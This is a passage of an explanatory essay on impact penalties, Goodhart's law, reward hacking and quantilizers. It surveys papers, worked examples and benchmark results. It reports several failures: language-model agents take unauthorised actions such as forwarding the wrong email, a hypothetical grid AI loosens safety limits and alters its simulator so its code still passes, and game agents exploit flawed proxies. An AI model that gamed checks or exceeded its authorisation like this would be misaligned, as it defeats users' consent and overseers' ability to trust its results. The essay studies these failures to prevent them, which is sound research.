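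Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation on this benchmark in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used one auxiliary goal and didn't choose it for its content. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do that, then learned its real task with the penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

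| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The compressed number contains no information about which cells people want to protect, so this result is the best evidence that a measure that doesn't reflect human values can reduce harm in a complicated setting. The reductions are far from complete, though, and it is not clear why the method works. An agent with a simple penalty for changing any cell caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random.

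Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the small worlds, but in SafeLife the method performed poorly with more than two. Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder goal, a random weighted sum of the picture on the screen. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but made little difference in most of the others. So the choice of goal seems to matter, even if designers don't pick it to reflect anyone's values. A goal that captures some structure in the world may be easier for the agent to learn and give a more meaningful penalty.

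The agents were also tested on levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Even when every episode used a new level, some versions caused fewer side effects than an agent with no penalty.

### The yellow light

Armstrong later objected that no measure can be low-impact for every possible goal. He imagines a supposedly low-impact AI with four outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and its developers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. He then describes a goal that gives 100 points if there is no yellow light in the room during a particular hour and subtracts an astronomical number if there is one. By that standard, starting the war is the low-impact choice. Someone has to rule that goal out before an impact measure can rate the war as higher-impact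 than the yellow light, as everyone expects it to.

That goal is absurd, but some more natural goals cause a similar problem. An AI that cared about people and heavily discounted the future would find any delay in ending their suffering intolerable. If designers included that goal, even a short wait would count as a large impact.

Any measure of impact has to choose which effects to count, because every action is, strictly speaking, irreversible, and its effects spread outwards at the speed of light. A robot that walks round a vase to avoid breaking it permanently alters the convection currents in the room, but people think only the vase matters. Armstrong argues that a definition of impact can't draw this distinction from mathematics alone, and he includes his own earlier attempts in the criticism.

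He adds that designers often hide the distinction in the assumptions of their model. This fits the experiments well, since a state in the small grid worlds records where the robot, the crate and the person are, but nothing about the air. A goal that assigns random numbers to such states is random only about objects that somebody thought worth including. If the state also recorded thousands of air currents, the agent could almost never return to a state it had left. A measure based on reachability would then have trouble distinguishing breaking a vase from walking across the room. Wainwright and Eckersley report a mild form of this problem in SafeLife, where random events make nearly every state unique.

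Armstrong gives up only the hope of choosing what to measure without any reference to people. This doesn't affect his claim that a measure can still work with a slightly wrong definition of iron. He thinks choosing what to measure is harder than the rest of designing an impact measure, but strictly easier than giving an AI a complete set of human values. People with very different moral and political views would agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and can ignore convection currents.

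### Natural goals and attainable ones

One commenter replied that Armstrong was considering every conceivable goal, when only natural ones matter. Programmers often face proofs that no method works in every case, but still get decent results in most cases. An AI that divides the world into sensible categories probably wouldn't treat a hatred of yellow lights as a reasonable goal. The commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in such an AI, though not confidence that the risk was below one in a billion.

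Armstrong answered that this was his point, since designers then need some definition of "reasonable". The commenter was mainly defending work on making AIs accept correction, and shared much of Armstrong's pessimism about impact measures. The commenter thought these measures would either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop an AI from doing anything useful.

A second reply relies on the difference between utility and attainable utility. Armstrong's goal gives the yellow light a huge negative score, but attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still achieve across a whole set of goals. In the 2019 experiments, each auxiliary reward also lay between 0 and 1, so no single goal could dominate. In a made-up example, the agent has 30 auxiliary goals of equal size, the yellow light rules out one, and the war rules out 27. Dividing the penalty by the scale gives about 0.03 for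 the light and 0.9 for the war. So one eccentric goal does little harm if designers limit its size and the war affects most of the others.

Turner put the distinction more broadly when discussing another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot can kick a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The bucket might be worthless, or the water might have a particular salt content or great sentimental value. Turner thought this missed the purpose of his method, which is to prevent the agent from catastrophically taking away people's power to get what they want, not to work out which things they would mind losing. Leaving the bucket alone carries no real risk.

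Armstrong replied that sometimes the robot must not kick the bucket and sometimes it has to. If it refuses every action that some goal would count as a terrible and permanent loss, it can't do anything. Another participant summed up his objection as saying that a measure with no information about human preferences will give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket and a worthless one. Armstrong accepted the summary, and Turner called it cogent but said there was a deeper disagreement about what needs to be done.

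### Taking over the world and forwarding the wrong email

Armstrong and Turner can both be right, because they want the measure to do different things. Armstrong wants it to separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones, and whether ruining a bucket is acceptable depends entirely on people's preferences. Turner wants it to separate a takeover from ordinary work. The theorems about power give some reason to expect a large gap between those two, whatever goals the designers draw. If the gap is large enough, a penalty can tolerate a good deal of error, and it would be reasonable to accept a few ruined buckets in order to prevent a takeover.

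The weak point in Turner's position is that the method measures what the agent can achieve and uses that as a proxy for what people can achieve. The two usually change together when an agent seizes resources, since it gains at other people's expense. But the proxy could fail in a nuclear war, because the AI might lose very little if its power supply and factories were safe underground.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make a related objection on a smaller scale. In a workshop, an agent takes a tool and carries it about for the whole shift, long after it has finished with it. Its own ability to use the tool is intact, but nobody else can get on with their work. They would have the agent consider how well others can do after it has finished, by adding the following to its reward at the end of the task:

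$$\alpha \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a guess about how much others could achieve from the final state $s'$, $P(V)$ is the probability of that guess, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the agent gives to what others could achieve (the formula omits a discount factor). This approach protects other people's abilities directly, but the designers need a rough idea of what those people might want.

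Paul Christiano questions whether terrible outcomes would involve more objective impact than good ones, a doubt that applies even to a perfect measure of takeovers. If people use AI to cope with a world that is changing faster and faster, the outcome they intend is itself a very large impact. He thinks disaster is more likely to come from people gradually losing track of what is going on than from an AI having much more impact than anyone wanted.

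The designers of these measures have suggested adding some information about human interests. Because people care much more about reaching some states than others, Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 learning a weight for each state from human feedback, and in 2020 they suggested learning the likely future tasks in the same way. Even Turner and colleagues, whose random goals worked well, speculated that an agent in a more realistic setting would do better with a few relevant ones. They would first train the agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use those skills as auxiliary goals when giving it a more ambitious job. None of this requires an exact account of human values. A goal about handling vases makes the agent sensitive to anything that affects vases, even if the definition of a vase is slightly wrong.

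As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of random auxiliary goals on agents built from language models. In the closest work, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty but replace the random goals with scoring functions they chose mainly for safety.

The side effects such agents cause today are mostly of Armstrong's kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents changed or sent something without authorisation in 15.2% of runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Even among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised action. Unauthorised actions were most common, at 38.8% of runs, when the request was ambiguous, although the models had been instructed to ask in such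 cases.

In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", and the thread contains two with that subject. The benchmark counts sending either one without asking as a violation. Its designers could detect this because they had specified what the user had authorised in every task. A measure based on random goals would probably miss it, because forwarding the wrong email changes the agent's future abilities about as much as forwarding the right one. A penalty heavy enough to prevent the mistake would therefore also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

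## How inexact can a goal be before maximising it does harm?

A goal has to be more accurate than a penalty, because the option that scores highest has to be a good one. Whether a small error in the goal makes a bad option score highest depends mostly on the kind of error.

Suppose the school lets the tutoring program maximise a score. If quiz marks depend partly on which questions happen to come up, the score contains noise. If the score leaves out pupils' sleep, it has a missing term. If it gives points for every past paper a pupil finishes, it treats a means to understanding as an end in itself. Noise is usually the least dangerous of these errors, unless it is occasionally very large.

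### Noise in the measure

Write the proxy as the intended value plus an error:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$G$ is the intended value of an option, $M$ is its score on the proxy, and $\xi$ is the error, which is positive when the score is too high.

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option with a score of 6 then has an expected intended value of 3. The two parts have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the score. If their variances differ, the rule is

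$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m$$

A score of 6 or more turns up about once in 90,000 options. If the agent searches roughly $10^{17}$ options, enough to find a score of 12, the expected intended value of its choice rises to 6. In this regressional form of Goodhart's law, half of the score is still error, but the agent's choice keeps getting better.

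The result changes if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang prove this for several distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the table, intended values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in some of their theorems, and the errors are illustrative. Each entry is the expected intended value of an option with the given score.

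| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Power law, density proportional to $1/x^{3.5}$ | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

An option that scores 100 must have an error between 99 and 100. Under the normal distribution, an error of 99 is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as an error of 100, so the option's intended value is almost certainly close to 1. Under the power law, an error of 99 is only about 4% more likely than an error of 100, so the score gives almost no information about the option's intended value. Its expected value is therefore about 0.5, the average for options chosen at random. The exponential distribution lies between these cases, because adding 1 to the error divides its likelihood by the same factor whether the error is 1 or 99.

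El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential case a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. They call the power-law case strong, because past a certain point higher scores go with lower intended values. If the intended values also follow a power law, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If very large intended values are more common than very large errors, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top of the range. If the errors have the thicker tail, a very high score probably reflects a very large error.

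A high correlation between the proxy and the goal is therefore only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to maximise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when the errors have thick tails, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counter-productive, where $\rho$ is the correlation. By this rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for selecting the top 14% or more. To select the top 1%, designers would need a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule is rough, and when the goal itself follows a power law, the harm starts only at much smaller fractions.

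### When the error depends on the outcome

Those results assume that the error is independent of how good the option is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption in two cases.

In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. For large $m$,

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

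With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, this is again half the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction always positive. They call this form benign because the goal rises without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options shrinks towards zero.

Their assumption matters. Suppose the error varies more than the goal and tends to be largest for the worst options, with $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$. The fraction is then $-0.25$, so an option with a score of 6 has an expected intended value of $-1.5$. This would happen with a quiz if the lessons that taught least were also the easiest way to raise marks. Maximising quiz marks would then do harm, even though every distribution involved is a bell curve.

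In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the intended value is never negative and averages 1, while the error follows a power law and is large mainly when the intended value is close to zero. If the smallest possible error is 1 and its density falls as $1/x^b$, the expected intended value at scores above $m$ is about $1/m^{b-1}$. At scores above 100, that is about one ten-thousandth for $b = 3$ and one millionth for $b = 4$. They call this strong, meaning that the expected intended value falls to its minimum, a stricter definition than the 2024 paper uses. A thinner tail makes the fall faster here, so the outcome depends on whether the largest errors go with the worst outcomes as well as on the thickness of the tail.

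El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved that optimising a proxy can make the expected intended value fall without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. In their theorem, the error's tail is thickest for the worst outcomes, which a tester who checked only averages and variances would miss.

They also give a small simulation of a recommendation algorithm. The user's stated taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true satisfaction score. The highest true score was 56,539, but the candidate with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986.

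Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers can't find out in advance which case they are in, because measuring the error would require the exact goal, which nobody can write down. They conclude that harm from continued optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. This conclusion needs a further reason, because not knowing the tail of the error's distribution doesn't show that it is thick. Their further reason is that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This kind of error comes from terms missing from the proxy, which do more predictable damage than noise.

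### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about. More of each is always better, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete because increasing any of them uses up a limited resource.

In their example, a platform recommends content to its users, and the designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. The table shows where the agent ends up under several proxies.

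| What the proxy counts | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| All four, with weights of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 19.8 |
| All but well-being | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Suppose the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which gives a true utility of 16. An agent that maximises revenue and engagement at first raises true utility, because both are in short supply. True utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The agent keeps going, and true utility falls to 14.1, below its starting value. The proxy's score rises throughout, even though it measures revenue and engagement correctly.

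Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase something the proxy includes.

A second theorem shows that if an unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes people's well-being below any chosen level. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the feasible states that people would accept are bounded. Roughly, this means that people won't accept ever more of one thing as compensation for ever less of another. If the agent could always trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, and people valued both equally, it could keep trading without hurting anyone, but diminishing returns and rising costs make continued trading harmful.

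The loss in the platform example is limited because, under a sum of squares, pushing an attribute further below zero uses up more of the resource. The loss can be unlimited only if the agent can always gain a little by pushing an unmentioned attribute further down, for example if a platform could always earn slightly more by making its users slightly more miserable.

The theorem also depends on competition between the attributes. A comment on the blog post *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. Similarly, an AI might produce something people value as a by-product, even if its objective omits it. But by-products can disappear when the agent switches to a more efficient method. A tutoring program may at first give lessons that pupils enjoy, because enjoyment keeps them working, then replace them with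 less enjoyable drills that produce higher marks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their result as support for impact penalties and for updating the objective as the agent works. A penalty fits their model well because, if it covers diversity and well-being even crudely, the agent can no longer reduce them without lowering its score.

### The dispute over fragile values

The best-known claim that a goal must be exact is about goals that leave something out. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that any future not shaped by a goal system with a detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". A summary republished as *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile* describes a designer who leaves out one thing and gets everything else right, but still produces a dull, flat or pointless future. For instance, an AI that valued pleasant experiences but not variety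 might find the best one and repeat it for ever.

Katja Grace replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that small differences in values need not be catastrophic. People's values already differ, so human values are a range rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell within that range, the future it brought about need not be worse than one another person would choose.

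Yudkowsky is describing a goal that gives one value no weight, while Grace is describing one that includes every value but gets the weights somewhat wrong. In the platform example, getting two weights wrong by 20% lowers true utility by only 1%, but leaving out well-being lowers it by about 13%. The gap is far wider if each value is essential, so that the four numbers are multiplied instead of added. Leaving out well-being then reduces the product from 625 to zero, whereas the 20% errors reduce it only to about 612 if the proxy is also a product, with those errors in its exponents.

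So both can be right about the error they describe. They disagree about which error a real AI would have, and outward similarity is a poor guide to that. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* quotes a comparison between classical utilitarians, who want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering. The two groups share human bodies, brains and even styles of thinking, but under extreme optimisation the first would seek bliss and the second an empty universe. Their values look only slightly different in everyday life, but a strict negative utilitarian's objective gives happiness no weight. The difference is therefore a missing term, which is hard to see under weak optimisation.

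### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also contain a term that shouldn't be there. Suppose an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but the assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it will serve more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

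*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can give the worst possible result. Its example has three states, which can be pictured as an AI therapist waiting for a patient, treating the patient with an unpleasant exercise, and recording a cure. Waiting is worth 0 per turn, the exercise −1, and a cure 200. A new patient arrives on 1 turn in 100. During the exercise, the therapist can either move on to the cure or repeat the exercise indefinitely.

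If it always moves on, each cycle takes an average of 102 turns, and the average reward per turn is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (200 - 1)}{1 + 2 \times 0.01} \approx 1.95$$

But the designers learn the reward from people's choices, and people choose the exercise because they expect it to lead to a cure. A state's value is the total future reward that people expect from it, compared with the long-run average. If the value of waiting is set at 0, a cure has a value of about 198 and the exercise about 195. People who care only about cures would therefore value the exercise almost as highly as a cure.

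Now suppose that the learned reward is 98% true reward and 2% value. The exercise gets

$$0.98 \times (-1) + 0.02 \times 195 \approx 2.9$$

and a cure still gets about 200. The therapist can collect 2.9 on every turn by repeating the exercise for ever. If it cures the patient, it has to wait for another one, and its average falls to about 2. So it repeats the exercise, and the true reward is −1 on every turn, the lowest average possible. Any learned reward above about 1.98 for the exercise has this effect, which is less than 1% of the reward for a cure.

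Marklund and colleagues prove this in general for the three-state world. However small the share of value in the learned reward, the policy that maximises that reward gets the worst result if the cure is valuable enough and patients are rare enough. They expect the same problem wherever an agent can't often visit the states people want most but can repeat a valuable, unrewarding step towards them. They leave a theorem for more complex environments to future work.

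A common way of training reward models can lead to this error. People compare pairs of short clips, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also judge where the clip is heading, the method learns only the value function when each clip covers a single step, and a mixture of the reward and the value function when clips are longer. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

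An error that looks small on each turn can therefore be large in total. In the therapist's case, the learned reward for the exercise is wrong by about 4 on a scale that goes up to 200. But the agent can collect that error on every turn, and the best honest policy earns an average of less than 2.

### When can no improvement in the proxy do harm?

Designers might hope to find a proxy so well chosen that raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Formally, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

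$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals of the two rewards.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the kitchen is never worth more to the owner than a room the proxy counts.

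Ignoring differences in importance works similarly. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues draw the rough lesson that a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter less than any detail that stays in.

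This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic on half of all days, averages a true reward of 1.5. Under the unhackable proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, it averages 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 but its true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. By randomising, an agent can trade a little of one activity for a little of another at almost any rate, so when two rewards weight activities differently, some trades will raise one reward and lower the other. The result still holds if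 we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. But if the agent has a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable pair outside these two exceptions.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic and bedroom cleans at least two rooms out of three, which most owners would accept. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker test, under which a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy that people already find acceptable. In the paper's driving example, average speed tracks commuting time under typical human driving, but the policy that maximises speed leads to longer commutes than human driving does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the weaker test and proves that its repaired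 rewards pass. This test seems more useful for deciding whether an inexact goal is safe to maximise, because designers mostly need to know whether the result will be worse than what they have now, and few proxies would pass the stricter one.

### How much would designers have to specify?

Even the weaker test may be hard to pass when the agent is very capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a safe objective would need. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and maximises the objective.

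They compare two robots. One is controlled by an untrained neural network and knows nothing about its surroundings, so it falls over and lies there, useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary goal. It knows exactly how to rearrange the world, and people probably couldn't live in the result. They define a catastrophe as any outcome worse than a threshold set between these two results. Competence causes the danger, because an incompetent agent can't reach the extreme outcomes.

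Let $V^\dagger$ be the threshold, and let $q$ be the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in, for whichever outcome is easiest. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

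$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - q}\right]$$

The part in brackets grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so must describe a safe one for every situation the agent might face.

With illustrative values of $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to learn about someone's preferences, but not obviously impossible. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger requirement, since describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody knows how to measure $p$ or $q$ for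 a real system, so the theorem is more convincing about the form of the problem than about its size.

The theorem also assumes that how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, and that whether an outcome is possible is unrelated to how good it is. The first assumption is doubtful, since someone who learns that people hate a blackout in one city can guess that they would hate one in the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may hardly reduce the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But human preferences also have patterns across very different outcomes, which the second theorem doesn't cover.

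One of the paper's examples shows why designers would find it hard to list the exceptions. An AI that runs software for an electricity grid is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. As with the wishes made to the Outcome Pump, each patch to the objective would rule out only one failure. The paper also proves that an objective containing very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly.

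### Conditions for a harmless error

*On the fragility of values* gives the simplest guarantee. Let $U$ be a complete account of what people value, and let $W$ be any other function that stays between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises $U + W$ will leave $U$ at most 1 unit below its maximum, because $W$ can't make up for a larger loss. If a loss of one unit is minor, the world the AI creates will be good, whatever $W$ is. More generally, if the error in a proxy for $U$ always lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, maximising the proxy leaves $U$ at most $2\delta$ below its maximum.

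The bound has to hold for the total error over everything the agent might do, including plans nobody has thought of. Bounding the average error on ordinary behaviour isn't enough, and neither is bounding the error on a single turn, as the AI therapist example shows. The post therefore calls values robust once someone has fully defined them, but fragile while someone is still defining them.

If designers can't bound the total error, they need a separate reason to tolerate each kind of error the goal contains:

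- Noise does little harm if it is unrelated to the intended value and large errors die away at least as fast as in a normal distribution.
- A missing term does little harm if the agent gains nothing by running it down, or if running it down as far as possible would cost people little.
- A wrongly rewarded means does little harm if the agent can't keep collecting the reward, or if repeating the means pays less per turn than going on to the end.

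A short list of options can replace all of these, because people can inspect every option and remove the bad ones. This is why the tutoring program was safe when it chose among three lesson plans from teachers, even though its score did not count sleep.

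## Does limiting optimisation make up for an inexact definition?

When there are too many options for people to check, designers can start from a reference policy they already accept, such as the way teachers plan lessons, and limit how far the agent can depart from it to improve on it. An agent that copies the policy exactly needs no objective. The further it can depart from the policy, the more accurate its objective must be, and if it is free to do anything, the objective must be almost exact.

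### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI tasked with winning money on the stock market. If its objective is only about money, a maximiser will give no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, favouring actions that the reference policy takes more often.

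Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the reference policy takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Throwing away all but a fraction $q$ of the probability makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be any harm that the proxy fails to count, where $c(a)$ is never negative. Then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c]$$

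The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's.

Suppose pupils lose an average of one minute of sleep a night under teachers' lesson plans, and the tutoring program picks from the top 1% of those plans by quiz marks. Pupils will then lose at most 100 minutes a night on average. They will lose that much only if all the lost sleep comes from the top 1% of plans. If sleep is unrelated to marks, the average loss stays at one minute. The designers don't have to define sleep or even realise that it is at risk, because the same hundredfold limit applies to every harm the proxy leaves out.

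A hundred minutes is a lot of sleep, but the bound is more reassuring for rare disasters. If one plan in a million sends every pupil the answers, a maximiser will choose that plan every time, while the 1% quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Picking the best of $n$ plans drawn from the reference policy gives the same kind of guarantee, since no plan becomes more than $n$ times as likely.

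*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's proof that quantilizers offer the best guarantee available when the proxy can overstate how good an action is but never understate it. The guarantee weakens if the proxy also leaves out benefits. Suppose some plans improve sleep by up to 10 minutes. The average loss of one minute could then come from 99% of plans adding 10 minutes each and 1% removing 1,090 each. If the plans in that 1% also score highest on the proxy, the quantilizer picks only from them. Carey proves that if the omitted benefits and harms have no limit, only exact imitation of the reference policy guarantees anything.

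### Is the reference policy safe enough?

If the reference policy has a small chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer's chance may be as high as $p/q$. With $q = 1\%$, a reference chance of one in a million means the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000, but a reference chance of one in 100 gives an upper bound of 1, which guarantees nothing.

Repeated use makes the requirement stricter. An agent that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, has nearly a 10% chance of causing at least one. Testing can't easily show that a reference policy is safe enough. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million times, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

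Designers also need a reference policy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, questions whether they should get one by training a language model on human writing and asking it what a good person would do. Asking what an unusually capable person would do would make the model more useful, but it would draw on a riskier class of actions, and the model might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be such a person. The post also argues that a quantilizer adds little optimisation for the computation and risk involved. Choosing from the top 1% takes about a hundred samples and multiplies the bound on harm by 100, but narrows the choice by only 6.6 bits of information. According to the post, developers would probably do better by training a bigger model for longer. One reply objects that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than agents that don't imitate people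 at all.

Carey tested quantilizers on three video games with misleading proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned that way. People who controlled the robot well tended to lean it more, but an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned to copy only the highest-scoring human games, and they earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three video games.

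The quantilizers did less well against an agent that copied all the human games. In the hopping world, the quantilizer that copied the top 1% clearly beat this imitator, but in the other two worlds the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it did. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball. A learned copy only approximates the ideal quantilizer, and it has fewer games to learn from as $q$ gets smaller, so it may lose some of its usefulness before the guarantee becomes relevant.

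### The penalty that chatbot developers use

Chatbot developers already limit optimisation. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, the company tries not to optimise its reward models too much. During training, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original chatbot. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

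Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the original chatbot's probability of giving answer $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the trained chatbot's. The divergence is zero if the two chatbots behave identically. For a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, it is about 4.6.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how a chatbot's quality changed as optimisation against a reward model moved it further from its original behaviour. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Quality rose at first and then fell, but the fall was gentler when the reward model being optimised was larger or had more training data.

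*Correlated Proxies* reports a later measurement of the same effect, again with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The original chatbot had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training on the proxy without a penalty. Training with the best KL penalty prevented this loss but improved the true reward only slightly, to 16.81.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty doesn't make an inexact reward safe if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks too slowly as the error gets larger. An agent can then behave almost exactly like the original model and occasionally produce an answer whose reward is far too high.

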